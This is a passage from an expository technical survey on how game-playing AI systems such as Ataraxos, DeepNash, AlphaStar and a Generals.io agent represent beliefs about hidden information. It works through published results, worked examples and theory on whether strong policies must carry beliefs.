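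The belief network probably helps, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. If the measurements are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 10 to 130 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to larger than the 53 points gained from search with random-play probabilities. Sokota and colleagues also warn that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego, because the randomness of good play can compress the differences between players.

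The move network is strong by itself. Sokota and colleagues also built a version of Ataraxos for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces. Its belief network was still in training when the matches began, so the move network played without search. It won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat by 26 wins to 21 with three draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14 with five draws, although he had already had 50 games to study its style. The larger margin is consistent with a benefit from search and beliefs together, but two 50-game series cannot establish the size of that benefit.

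### When the opponent does not play like Ataraxos

Even a perfectly trained belief network would give the right probabilities only for an opponent who follows Ataraxos's self-play policy. Players who faced Ataraxos noticed that it puts Bombs in its front two rows, and its Flag in a back corner, more often than humans do. Early in a game against a human, the belief network therefore probably overestimates how many Bombs are near the front.

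Sokota and colleagues address this partly with *dropout*, which randomly ignores 20% of the signals at certain points inside the belief network during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. This is meant to make its predictions more sensible in positions that self-play would rarely or never produce. Bayes' rule can break down in such positions, as it did in poker, but a network always produces a prediction. However, dropout gives the network no information about how humans arrange their pieces. At best, it helps the network make a reasonable estimate of what Ataraxos would hold in a similar position.

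They also answer that the search doesn't need a correct belief about the human, because it is meant to imitate a step of self-play training, where the opponent is Ataraxos itself. The belief network approximates what that opponent would be hiding, the move network plays that opponent's moves in the rollouts, and the final estimates predict the result if both sides play as Ataraxos would. The averages therefore approximate the values that self-play would give, whoever the actual opponent is.

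This is a good defence if the goal is a policy that is hard to exploit. As the coin game showed, a player who responds too strongly to a belief about the opponent becomes predictable, even if the belief is correct. But the approach also keeps Ataraxos from exploiting an opponent's habits. The sampled boards may be a poor guide to where a particular human has put the Flag, and the match against Niemeijer didn't test this separately.

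The results in other games allow a rough check. In *dou dizhu*, Sokota and colleagues measured the average score of their program with and without search against several opponents:

| Opponent | Score without search | Score with search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos's own policy network | 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 | 0.047 |
| DouZero | 0.286 | 0.350 | 0.064 |

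(The score of 0 is by symmetry, since the policy network would be playing itself.) Search helped against all three, but about twice as much against the policy that the belief network had learned to predict. We would expect this if the beliefs were less accurate for unfamiliar opponents. But the rollouts also assume the wrong opponent, so the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the beliefs.

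The assumption can also be exactly right. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In the five-player version, a team using only the policy network got a perfect score in 27% of games. When one player used search and the other four kept to the policy network, this rose to 39%. The searching player's belief network had learned from the same policy the other four followed. When all five searched, the team got a perfect score in 58% of games.

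### Learning during the game

Ataraxos makes only one update per move, so extra computation can make its estimates more accurate but cannot improve its policy much. Sokota and colleagues list this as a limitation. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) instead keep training the policy network during play, starting from the current position, for as many updates as time allows.

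This makes a fixed belief more dangerous. As in the rock-paper-scissors example for ReBeL, a tiny imbalance in the assumed policy can make a one-sided, exploitable reply look best. One small update shifts play only slightly toward that reply, but continued training can shift it completely.

Kubicek and colleagues test two remedies. The first keeps pulling the policy back toward the original throughout the extra training, as Ataraxos does in its single step. The second adapts DeepStack's gadget game, which usually requires a list of every hand the opponent might hold. Their version replaces the list with sampled positions and a small temporary network that learns, for each position, whether the opponent should follow or terminate.

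The gadget game also requires a different belief network, one whose samples do not depend on an assumed policy for the opponent. Suppose two hidden positions are otherwise equally likely, but the opponent's self-play policy leads to the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Self-play games will then contain the first position four times as often. Kubicek and colleagues divide each training example's weight by the opponent's probability of reaching it, which gives weights of 1.25 and 5 and makes the two positions count equally again. The opponent's choices in the gadget game then determine which positions matter most. This addresses the weakness in Ataraxos's beliefs more directly than dropout does, because the search accounts for any position that would be good for the opponent, whether or not Ataraxos would have played that way.

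The belief network also has to keep learning during play, because the probability of reaching each hidden position changes as the policy changes. A fixed network would keep producing samples that fit the old policy.

In small games, where Kubicek and colleagues could calculate exploitability, all the methods improved weak policies, and the gadget game improved them most. But in two of the three games, the gadget game made the strongest starting policies slightly more exploitable, perhaps because of noise in the samples and value estimates. In larger games, all the new methods did better than the single-update search that Ataraxos uses. In Battleship, a program that learned during play won more than 80% of games against a policy that didn't, while the single update gave only a marginal gain. The unsafe method, which relies on a belief based on the original policy, often won more than the gadget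 game did, as it had in some of the poker experiments. But the opponents in these matches were similar programs, so the results don't measure how much a determined opponent could exploit either method. Kubicek and colleagues did not test the methods in Stratego.

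## Policies that compute no belief: DeepNash and AlphaStar

Ataraxos's move network plays well even without the belief network or the search. DeepNash, a Stratego program that DeepMind published in 2022, is little more than a network of this kind. The network takes in what the player can see and outputs a probability for each move, and nothing in the program lists or samples the opponent's hidden pieces. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, also goes straight from observations to actions. What either policy could infer about hidden facts depends on how much of the past it can access, which differs greatly between the two programs.

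### What DeepNash receives

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that they "don't build an explicit opponent model tracking belief space". In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022), they add that such modelling would be ineffective or even impossible early in a game, when the program knows little about the enemy pieces.

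The network's input is a stack of 82 grids, each the size of the 10 × 10 board:

| Number of grids | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two lakes, which no piece can enter |
| 12 | DeepNash's own pieces, with one grid for each type |
| 12 | The probability of each type for each enemy piece |
| 12 | The same probabilities for DeepNash's own pieces, as the opponent could work them out |
| 40 | The last 40 moves |
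| 2 | How close the game is to an automatic draw, by total length and by moves since the last attack |
| 3 | The phase of the game, whether to choose a piece or a destination next, and the piece just chosen |

The probabilities come from counting the assignments of types that would make the moves so far legal, with each assignment considered equally likely. At the start, 6 of the enemy's 40 pieces are Bombs and 8 are Scouts, so each piece has a 15% chance of being a Bomb and a 20% chance of being a Scout. A piece that moves one square can be neither a Bomb nor the Flag, so its chance of being a Scout rises to 8/33, or 24%. If it moves several squares at once, it must be a Scout.

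Suppose that late in the game the enemy has ten hidden pieces, including three Bombs and the Flag, and that four of the ten have moved. The three Bombs must be among the other six, so each of those has a 1/2 chance of being a Bomb. (The formula that Perolat and colleagues print gives 3/10, because it divides by all ten hidden pieces. Either the formula contains a slip or DeepNash's input understated the danger of Bombs.)

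These numbers are a crude belief, much like the random-play probabilities in Ataraxos's input. A piece that moves away from a known Colonel gets the same probabilities as one that approaches it. If DeepNash infers anything from such behaviour, its network must do so using the grids that record recent moves.

### Forty moves of memory

DeepNash's network is convolutional, so it processes the board much as an image-recognition network processes a picture. It has no recurrent memory, so nothing it computes on one move carries over to the next, and its only record of earlier moves is what the input contains. (Perolat and colleagues mention an LSTM state when describing their training infrastructure, but the network they specify has no recurrent layer.)

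DeepNash's input includes the last forty moves, twenty by each player, in a game that can last 2,000. Its only information about earlier moves is the current position, which pieces have moved, and which piece types the players have revealed.

Suppose an enemy piece stood next to DeepNash's revealed Marshal and did not attack. A Spy captures the Marshal if it attacks first, so this piece is very unlikely to be the Spy. The network can use that evidence for 40 moves. After that, the input gives the piece the same chance of being the Spy as any other hidden piece that has moved.

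Perolat and colleagues noticed problems of this kind in games against people, and added a rule outside the network. They assumed that a Spy always attacks a known Marshal, and that a Marshal or General always attacks certain weaker pieces when nothing can recapture. If a player passes up such an attack with a piece, the rule sets the probability that the piece is of the attacking type to zero in the network's input from then on. The rule also applies to DeepNash's own pieces, and this seemed to bring most of the benefit, because DeepNash stopped making some bluffs that its earlier moves had already given away.

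This is an inference from behaviour under an assumed policy, so DeepNash does have a small explicit model of its opponent when the rule is on. The rule seemed to help against people, but it made no significant difference against a copy of DeepNash without it.

Sokota and colleagues report a related finding from Ataraxos, whose networks also receive the past only through prepared features. When they let the belief network process the sequence of past positions directly, it identified hidden pieces much better for the same amount of computation. The same change did not improve the move network comparably at this scale, partly because it slowed training and used more memory.

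### Regularised Nash Dynamics

DeepNash learns entirely by self-play, which can make policies cycle instead of converging. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins a point if they differ. If the first player mostly shows heads, the second learns to show tails, so the first switches to tails, and so on. The policies keep circling the equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time.

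CFR solves this problem by averaging the policies from all rounds. That is awkward with neural networks, because a program must either store every past network or train another one to imitate their average. Perolat and colleagues instead use *Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), which changes the rewards so that the current policy settles down by itself. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy for each player and adjust the rewards. A player who takes action *a* with probability π(*a*), when the reference probability is π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*), pays a penalty of η log(π(*a*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*)), and the opponent receives it. The constant η sets the size of the penalty.
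2. Let both players learn in the adjusted game by raising the probability of actions that do better than average, until their policies stop changing.
3. Make these policies the new reference policies.

At the end of step 2, each player's policy satisfies

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\eta}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the average original reward for action *a* against the opponent's policy. Ataraxos's search formula has much the same form.

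Perolat and colleagues work through matching pennies with η = 0.2 and reference policies that show heads 99.9% of the time. In the first round, the first player settles at 89.6% heads and the second at 26.3%. Solving again with these policies as the references gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%. R-NaD provably converges to the equilibrium in simple games like this one.

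In Stratego, the network replaces the exact calculation, so step 2 only approximately reaches its end point. Training took 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games.

Beliefs do enter this training, through the value function, a part of the network that learns to predict the result. Perolat and colleagues define the value of an observation *o* as

$$v(o)=\frac{\sum_{h\in o}\rho(h)\,v(h)}{\sum_{h\in o}\rho(h)}$$

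The sum covers every course of play *h* that fits the observation, and ρ(*h*) is the probability that the current policies produce *h*. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are the posterior from Bayes' rule, but self-play supplies them without explicit calculation, as it does for Ataraxos's belief network.

For example, suppose 100 training games look the same to the player, who attacks a hidden piece in each. In 70, the piece is a Bomb and the player goes on to lose; in the other 30, the player wins. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the average result is −0.4, which the value function should learn to predict once the player has chosen to attack. This value depends on the 70% chance of a Bomb, but nobody could recover that chance from the value alone, because a player with a weak army and no risk of hitting a Bomb might also have a value of −0.4.

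### How well DeepNash plays

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in the site's 2022 and all-time Stratego rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that these opponents were far below the top human level. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also did not know they faced a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly.

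At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. It was clearly strong, but not as strong as the best players. Ataraxos has since surpassed it, judging by Ataraxos's results against Niemeijer, who beat DeepNash at that event. The two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

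DeepNash won 98% to 100% of its games against five programs from a 2012 student competition, and Ataraxos won 97% to 99% against the same five, so we can't tell from games against these older programs which is stronger.

### A position worth 0.403

One of the Gravon games is the best-known evidence that DeepNash takes hidden information into account. At one point, DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel, while its human opponent still had every piece of those ranks or higher. But the opponent had revealed the Marshal, the General, a Colonel and two Majors, while none of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been revealed and only two had moved. DeepNash's value function rated the position at 0.403, equivalent to a 70% chance of winning if a draw counts as half a win, and DeepNash went on to win.

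The example shows that the value function does more than count material, but not that DeepNash had inferred anything about the opponent's unrevealed pieces. The input includes which pieces each side has revealed, so the network could have learned that revealed enemy pieces are good for DeepNash, much as a chess program learns that a rook is worth more than a bishop. The win is little evidence that the 70% forecast was accurate, because a single win is compatible with almost any forecast. Testing the forecast's accuracy would require the results of many positions with similar values.

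The same caution applies to DeepNash's bluffs. In another game, it chased a Colonel with an unrevealed Scout. The opponent took the Scout for the Marshal, sent the Spy to capture it, and lost the Spy. Self-play could have produced this bluff without any reasoning about what the opponent believes, by teaching DeepNash how often to chase with a Scout. The first player in Kuhn poker likewise bluffs correctly just by betting J with the right probability. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way.

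### AlphaStar's recurrent memory

StarCraft II players have to send out units to see what the opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, a coarse map, and some statistics at each step. An enemy building that AlphaStar has seen stays on the list as a snapshot after it disappears from view, but an enemy unit drops off the list as soon as it moves out of sight.

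If a scout finds six enemy tanks and is then destroyed, the next observation contains no tanks. Any record of them has to be in AlphaStar's LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory vector that it updates at every step. In principle, this vector can hold information from any earlier point in the game, whereas DeepNash's list of moves has a fixed length. But AlphaStar isn't explicitly trained to remember the tanks. The LSTM learns to store information about them only to the extent that this helps AlphaStar imitate people, predict results or win.

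AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained for 44 days in a *league*, a growing collection of current and past agents, some of them trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. The final agents reached Grandmaster, StarCraft's highest official online rank, with each of the game's three races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

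DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an earlier version that beat two professionals 5–0 each, although it could view all the visible parts of the map at once while they had to move a camera. In the online games, AlphaStar also used a camera, and it played anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues note that, because of this anonymity, the games do not directly measure how well it would play against an opponent who could study it over repeated games.

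### Hidden facts that only the value function receives

AlphaStar is trained with a value function that estimates its chance of winning. Vinyals and colleagues give this function AlphaStar's own observations and also the opponent's, which AlphaStar lacks in a real match. Training compares each result with the estimate, and if a game goes better than expected, the actions that led there become more likely.

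Suppose, for example, that the enemy's hidden army is equally likely to be weak or strong, and AlphaStar wins 90% of games against a weak army and 10% against a strong one, almost whatever it does next. A value function without access to the opponent's side predicts 50% in both cases, so every win looks much better than predicted, even though most wins come from facing a weak army. A value function that receives the opponent's side predicts 90% or 10%. With wins counted as 1 and losses as 0, the variance of the difference between result and prediction falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so AlphaStar needs fewer games to learn which actions helped.

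Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of giving the value function the opponent's observations, using a simplified setting with one map, one race and a fixed set of ten opponents. The agent trained with this information won 82% of its games on average, while the agent trained without it won 22%. When they played, both policies had the same inputs and the same kind of memory, and neither used the value function.

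The experiment therefore shows that hidden information makes training far more effective, but it does not directly test what the policy remembers. The better agent may have learned to keep track of unseen enemies, or just to manage its economy and fight better. An experiment that removed or shortened the LSTM's memory would test this more directly. Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of several other parts of the network, but not the LSTM's.

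### Networks trained to predict unseen units

In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018), Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues at Facebook took a more direct approach in the original StarCraft, known as Brood War. They trained a belief network called a *defogger*, after the "fog of war" that covers unseen parts of the map. It learned from about 65,000 recorded human games, from which a computer can reconstruct both what one player saw and what was really there.

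The defogger divides the map into large squares and estimates how many units of each type are in each square, at that moment or up to 30 seconds later. It combines convolutional layers with an LSTM. Synnaeve and colleagues compared it with simple rules, such as assuming that every unit is still where the player last saw it. They scored each method from 0 to 1 using F1, which is high only if most of the predicted units exist and most of the existing units are predicted. For hidden units at the current moment, the better of two defoggers scored 0.47, a large improvement on the best rule's 0.27, though it still missed about half of the occupied squares and about half of its predictions were wrong.

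They then supplied the predictions to a rule-based program, which normally remembers where it last saw each enemy unit. The program could use them to decide what to build, to direct its army (tactics), or both. Its win rates against other programs, in percent, were:

| Information about unseen enemies | Used for tactics | Used for building | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last known positions (normal play) | – | – | 61 |
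| Defogger, current moment | 57 | 62 | 59 |
| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50 | 59 | 49 |
| The true numbers and approximate positions | 57 | 66 | 72 |

With 1,820 games for each setting, the rise from 61% to 66% is probably real, although it is the best of nine results with the defogger. More surprisingly, accurate information made the program's tactics worse (57%, bottom row). Synnaeve and colleagues had not changed the program's rules, which its designers had tuned to win with ordinary vision. The defogger's estimates also fluctuated, so the army attacked when they were too low and retreated when they rose again, losing units without gaining anything. A policy that learns to play with the predictions as part of its input might avoid both problems, but this program could not learn.

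*High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018) used the hidden facts only as an extra training target. Its network chooses among 25 prepared strategies for the same kind of rule-based program. One branch from the network's LSTM predicts the chance of winning with each strategy, and a second predicts the opponent's true unit counts, including units out of sight. Training improves both predictions at once, which pushes the LSTM to store information about hidden units. The program never uses the second branch's output to choose a strategy.

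The extra target made almost no difference. Against the opponents used in training, the network won 87.8% of games without it and 87.9% with it, compared with 79.3% for the program when it never switched strategies. Against two new opponents, adding the target lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 57.9% against one and raised it from 70.6% to 72.3% against the other. Both changes were within the normal variation between sets of games.

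Perhaps the LSTM already stored whatever was useful about the opponent's army, or perhaps more exact knowledge rarely changes which of 25 strategies is best. Another comparison by Gehring and colleagues is consistent with both explanations. When they gave the network a list of all the enemy units it had seen, except those it had seen destroyed, instead of only the units currently visible, its win rate against the training opponents rose by less than one percentage point.

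### A superhuman policy with a hand-built memory

Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Each player tries to capture the opponent's *general*, a base at an unknown location, and sees only their own cells and the cells next to them. A public scoreboard shows each player's total land and army units. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with no belief network or recurrent memory to play the two-player game.

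Like DeepNash, it gets its memory as part of the input, but this memory covers much more of the past. It includes maps of every cell the agent has seen and every place where it has seen enemy units. For each cell, the input also records the size of the last enemy army seen there and how long ago that was. Two more inputs list the opponent's land and army totals for the last 512 turns. These totals reveal much about hidden moves. For example, capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, so if the opponent's army shrinks by that much with no visible battle, the opponent has probably just taken one.

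The agent learned by playing against its current self for seven days on four graphics processors, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Straka and colleagues did not use a league like AlphaStar's or extra rewards like those given to OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2. Over two months on the public ranking system, the agent won 946 of 1,147 games and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

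It won all 13 of its ranked games against Human.exe, a rule-based program with an explicit belief state. When armies disappear from view, Human.exe tracks them along several possible routes. It also works out where the general might be from scoreboard changes and the places where armies reappear. An explicit belief is evidently not enough to win, but the result does not show that the belief was useless, because the two programs differ in nearly every other way as well.

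Straka and colleagues also examined the trained network, a transformer. Its *attention heads* control how much each part of the network draws on each area of the board. Most had no clear interpretation, but one of the 56 seemed to follow the enemy general. In games where the agent had met enemy units but not yet found the general, this head gave most weight to the correct 3 × 3 block of cells on 32% of turns, and to that block or one next to it on 79%. Random guessing would achieve 1.6% and 12%. The input already records where enemy units have appeared, so a simple rule that guesses from those positions would be a fairer comparison.

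Straka and colleagues interpret the head as representing plausible locations for the general, but acknowledge that they have not shown that it affects the agent's moves. It may not, because the attention they measured feeds the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning, and the output that selects moves gets no direct input from that part. The head is in the sixth of seven layers, so its information could reach that output only through the seventh.

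## Must a strong policy carry a belief in its memory?

No part of the training of DeepNash, AlphaStar or the Generals.io agent scores the policy on guesses about hidden pieces or units. There is nevertheless an argument that any strong policy must form beliefs about them:

1. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the game is a decision problem for a single agent who cannot see everything.
2. In such a problem, the value of every action depends on the agent's *history* (everything it has seen and done so far) only through the belief.
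3. A strong agent must tell apart any two histories that call for different actions.
4. So the agent's memory must hold at least the part of the belief that affects its actions.

The first two steps are sound if the opponent is fixed. The third needs a correction, and the fourth is true in one sense and false in another.

### One agent against a fixed opponent

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model from operations research, into AI. In a POMDP, the world is in some hidden state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, the state changes to *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives an observation *o*′ with probability *O*(*o*′ | *s*′). Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, model poker as a POMDP in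 which the other players' actions are part of the random process that changes the state. For the second player in Kuhn poker, the state is the opponent's card and the betting so far, and the opponent's bluffing rate is one of the probabilities in *T*. If the opponent has a memory, the state must include that memory. Against AlphaStar, for example, the hidden state would include the contents of its LSTM as well as its army.

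Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the rule for updating a belief *b*. With a finite number of states, it is

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o'\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o'\mid s'')\sum_{s}T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum over *s* moves probability from old states to new ones, as when Mr. X takes a bus in Scotland Yard. The factor *O* then gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the only hidden fact is a card that never changes, the update is the same as the Bayes' rule calculation for a hidden hand.

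The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the new observation. The expected reward for an action also depends only on the current belief. An agent with the right belief can therefore forget its history without losing anything, which makes the belief a *sufficient statistic*.

In self-play, however, each update to the opponent's policy changes *T*, so a network that had learned the right beliefs for an earlier version of the opponent would have some of them wrong for the current one. In AlphaStar's league, the agent also meets many different opponents, so the hidden state has to include which one it is facing. After training, the agent faces people who play differently from any of these opponents. If a trained network does contain beliefs, we should expect them to fit the opponents it met in training, probably the recent ones best.

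### Which histories a memory must keep apart

Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results show only that an agent *can* play optimally by using beliefs, not that it has to use them. Nayebi then proves a version of the third step for agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening after one history and a 20% chance after another. An agent that distinguishes the two histories bets on the event after the first and against it after the second, and wins 80% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after both must use the same mix of bets for both, so it wins only 50% of the time on average if the histories are equally common. That is 37.5% less than the attainable 80%. In general, if one chance is at least γ above one half and the other at least γ below, an agent that confuses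 such pairs loses on average at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ) of the attainable success. An agent that loses less than this must distinguish the histories in at least some of the pairs.

The theorem covers only distinctions that the bets depend on. At even money, an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 60% or 90%, so optimal bets may not distinguish the two. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets can leave the probabilities undetermined. Recovering them requires offering the agent a choice between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. An agent that prefers the event to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% lottery evidently treats the event as between 65% and 75% likely.

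Bet sizes in no-limit poker work a little like these lotteries. On the last betting round, calling a pot-sized bet is profitable if the chance of winning is above 1/3, while calling a bet of twice the pot is profitable if it is above 2/5. A player who handles every size well must therefore be sensitive to more than whether they are the favourite. But the size of a bet is also evidence about the bettor's hand, so the chance of winning changes along with the chance needed to call.

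Related theorems cover knowledge of how the world works rather than beliefs about its current state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that anyone can reconstruct an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that achieves a wide range of goals in it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this to agents that randomize their choices and cannot see everything. Both results require an agent that accepts many goals, while a Stratego program has only one.

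An agent can also save memory by merging beliefs. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) divided the space of possible beliefs into regions that share an optimal action. A program can then store which region it is in and how each observation moves it to another, instead of storing the probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that in some cases this produces a controller with finite memory, even though the number of possible beliefs is infinite.

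However, two beliefs with the same best action now may still need to stay separate. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 followed by 1 can be sure that the random digit comes next and a 0 after that. If the observer sees 1 followed by 0, either digit could have been the random one. The next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the chance that the digit after it is 0 is only 1/4. An observer who merged the two cases would predict the next digit as well as one who kept them separate, but would do worse on the digit after it.

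The third step should therefore be that a strong agent must distinguish between histories that might require different actions *at any later point*. Even this applies only to an agent that cannot look back at earlier moves. DeepNash receives the last forty moves as input every time it moves, so it does not need to work out in advance what they imply.

### A perfect player that stores no belief

Imagine that the second player in Kuhn poker is a table with six entries:

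| Own card | After a check | After a bet |
|---|---|---|
| J | Bet one time in three | Always fold |
| Q | Always check | Call one time in three |
| K | Always bet | Always call |

The table contains the equilibrium policy, so a player who follows it plays perfectly. When the second player holds Q and faces a bet, the correct belief is that the opponent has J with probability 1/4, but that number does not appear in the table.

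Nobody could work out all the correct beliefs from the table either. In equilibrium, the first player bets J with some probability *a* between 0 and 1/3, and bets K three times as often. Suppose the second player holds Q and the first player checks. If *a* is 0, the first player checks with every card, so the probability of J is 1/2. If *a* is 1/3, the first player never checks with K, so the card must be J. The table's entry for this situation, "always check", is right for every *a* from 0 to 1/3.

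The table also contains something that the belief cannot supply, namely how often to call with Q when calling and folding are worth the same. The frequency of one third comes from the opponent's alternatives. A first player who checks with J loses the ante, which is −1. If the first player bluffs instead, K always calls, which costs 2 chips, and Q calls with probability *c*. The bluff is therefore worth

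$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\left[(1-c)-2c\right]=-\tfrac12-\tfrac32c$$

This equals −1 when *c* is 1/3. If the second player called less often, bluffing with J would become profitable. An equilibrium policy must get this frequency right, unlike a policy that only responds optimally to a fixed opponent.

A player using the table needs to know their own card and whether the opponent bet. Anyone with those two facts and the opponent's policy could calculate the posterior. In this sense, any strong agent's memory contains enough information to determine the parts of the belief that matter, but a recording of the game would contain it too. The table shows that an agent need not have *calculated* the belief, or stored it in a form that its other parts could use.

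Kamel and colleagues write that a network that predicts the next symbol in a record of play must carry information at least as strong as the distribution over hidden states. They start from the formula

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)=\sum_z p(x_{t+1}\mid z,h_t)\,p(z\mid h_t)$$

where *h*ₜ is the history and *z* the hidden state. The formula gives one way to compute the prediction on the left, by averaging over the belief on the right. A table that listed the correct prediction for every history would satisfy it too, without ever computing the average.

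A table is possible only because Kuhn poker is tiny. In Stratego, almost every mid-game position is new, so a network has to treat different histories alike when they have similar implications, and a belief is a good summary of what a history implies. This is a strong reason to expect something like beliefs in large networks, but the argument is about what is compact and easy to learn, so it doesn't prove that beliefs are necessary. A full belief over 10³³ arrangements would not fit into a network anyway, so at best the network could hold a summary, such as the chance that each piece is a Bomb.

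### Could a value network do without one?

A value network must predict how much a player will win, so it might seem to need a belief more than a policy does. In Kuhn poker, anyone who knows the payoffs can even calculate the belief from the network's output. If the opponent holds J with probability *p*, a call with Q is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2, so a network that values the call at −1 is right only if *p* is 1/4.

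This works because there are only two possible cards. In hold'em, a belief consists of more than a thousand probabilities, and the values of folding, calling and raising give at most three equations for finding them. Very different beliefs can therefore produce the same three values. A network could in principle learn those values directly from the results of past hands.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, tested this with recurrent networks that learned to predict rewards in simulated versions of experiments on mice. In one task, a mouse smells an odour, then gets a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later on 90% of trials and no drink on the other 10%. The model of the task has 25 hidden states, which record whether a drink is still coming and how much time has passed. The networks received only the odours and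 rewards, and were not trained to infer the hidden states.

In networks with 50 units, a linear probe explained 41% of the variance in the correct beliefs before training and 67% after, so training on values alone had made the memory more belief-like. But networks with only two units predicted value just as well, even though their memories matched the 25-state beliefs much less closely. Hennig and colleagues conclude that estimating value did not require a belief-like representation. The 41% is also a warning for anyone who uses probes, because a network with random weights still retains traces of recent observations, and a probe can extract a good deal from them.

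### What recurrent networks learn from reward

Lambrechts and colleagues studied agents that act as well as predict. They trained five types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, to estimate the value of each action. The agents normally took the action with the highest estimate. In one task, the T-maze, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and must remember this until it reaches the crossroads. In another, Mountain Hike, it crosses a mountain with only noisy readings of its altitude. In a harder version of Mountain Hike, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

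They measured how much the memory and the correct belief have in common by *mutual information*, the number of bits that one provides about the other. The correct belief came from the update formula in the mazes, and from a large sample of simulated states in the mountains. To estimate the mutual information, they trained a separate network *f* to give high scores to pairs of a memory vector *m* and a belief *b* from the same moment, and low scores to pairs matched at random. The scores give a lower bound:

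$$I(m;b)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\left[f(m,b)\right]-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\left[e^{f(m,b)}\right]$$

Mutual information rose during training in every task, and agents with more of it tended to earn more reward:

| Task | Linear correlation with reward | Rank correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, corridor of 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, corridor of 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
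| T-maze, 50 steps, 30% of moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the 50-step maze, the agent can be in 102 states, so a perfect memory would have log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits of mutual information with the belief. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

That minimum is surprisingly high, because an agent that can recognise the crossroads when it gets there needs to remember only one bit, up or down. The minimum is probably so high because these networks estimate values. The treasure is worth 4, and each step of delay reduces its value by 2%, so the right estimate is 4 at the crossroads but only about 1.5 at the start of the corridor. To get these values right, the network has to keep track of how far the agent has walked. Lambrechts and colleagues note that action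 values generally require a richer summary of the past than the optimal policy does, so their results are weaker evidence about a network that only outputs moves.

Mutual information also cannot distinguish a calculated belief from raw data. A memory that simply recorded every observation would score the maximum, because the belief is a function of the history. Another of their experiments helps here. They added up to several variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the task, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the memory came to contain less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. A plain recording would have kept both. (With four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze, since there was much more to know.)

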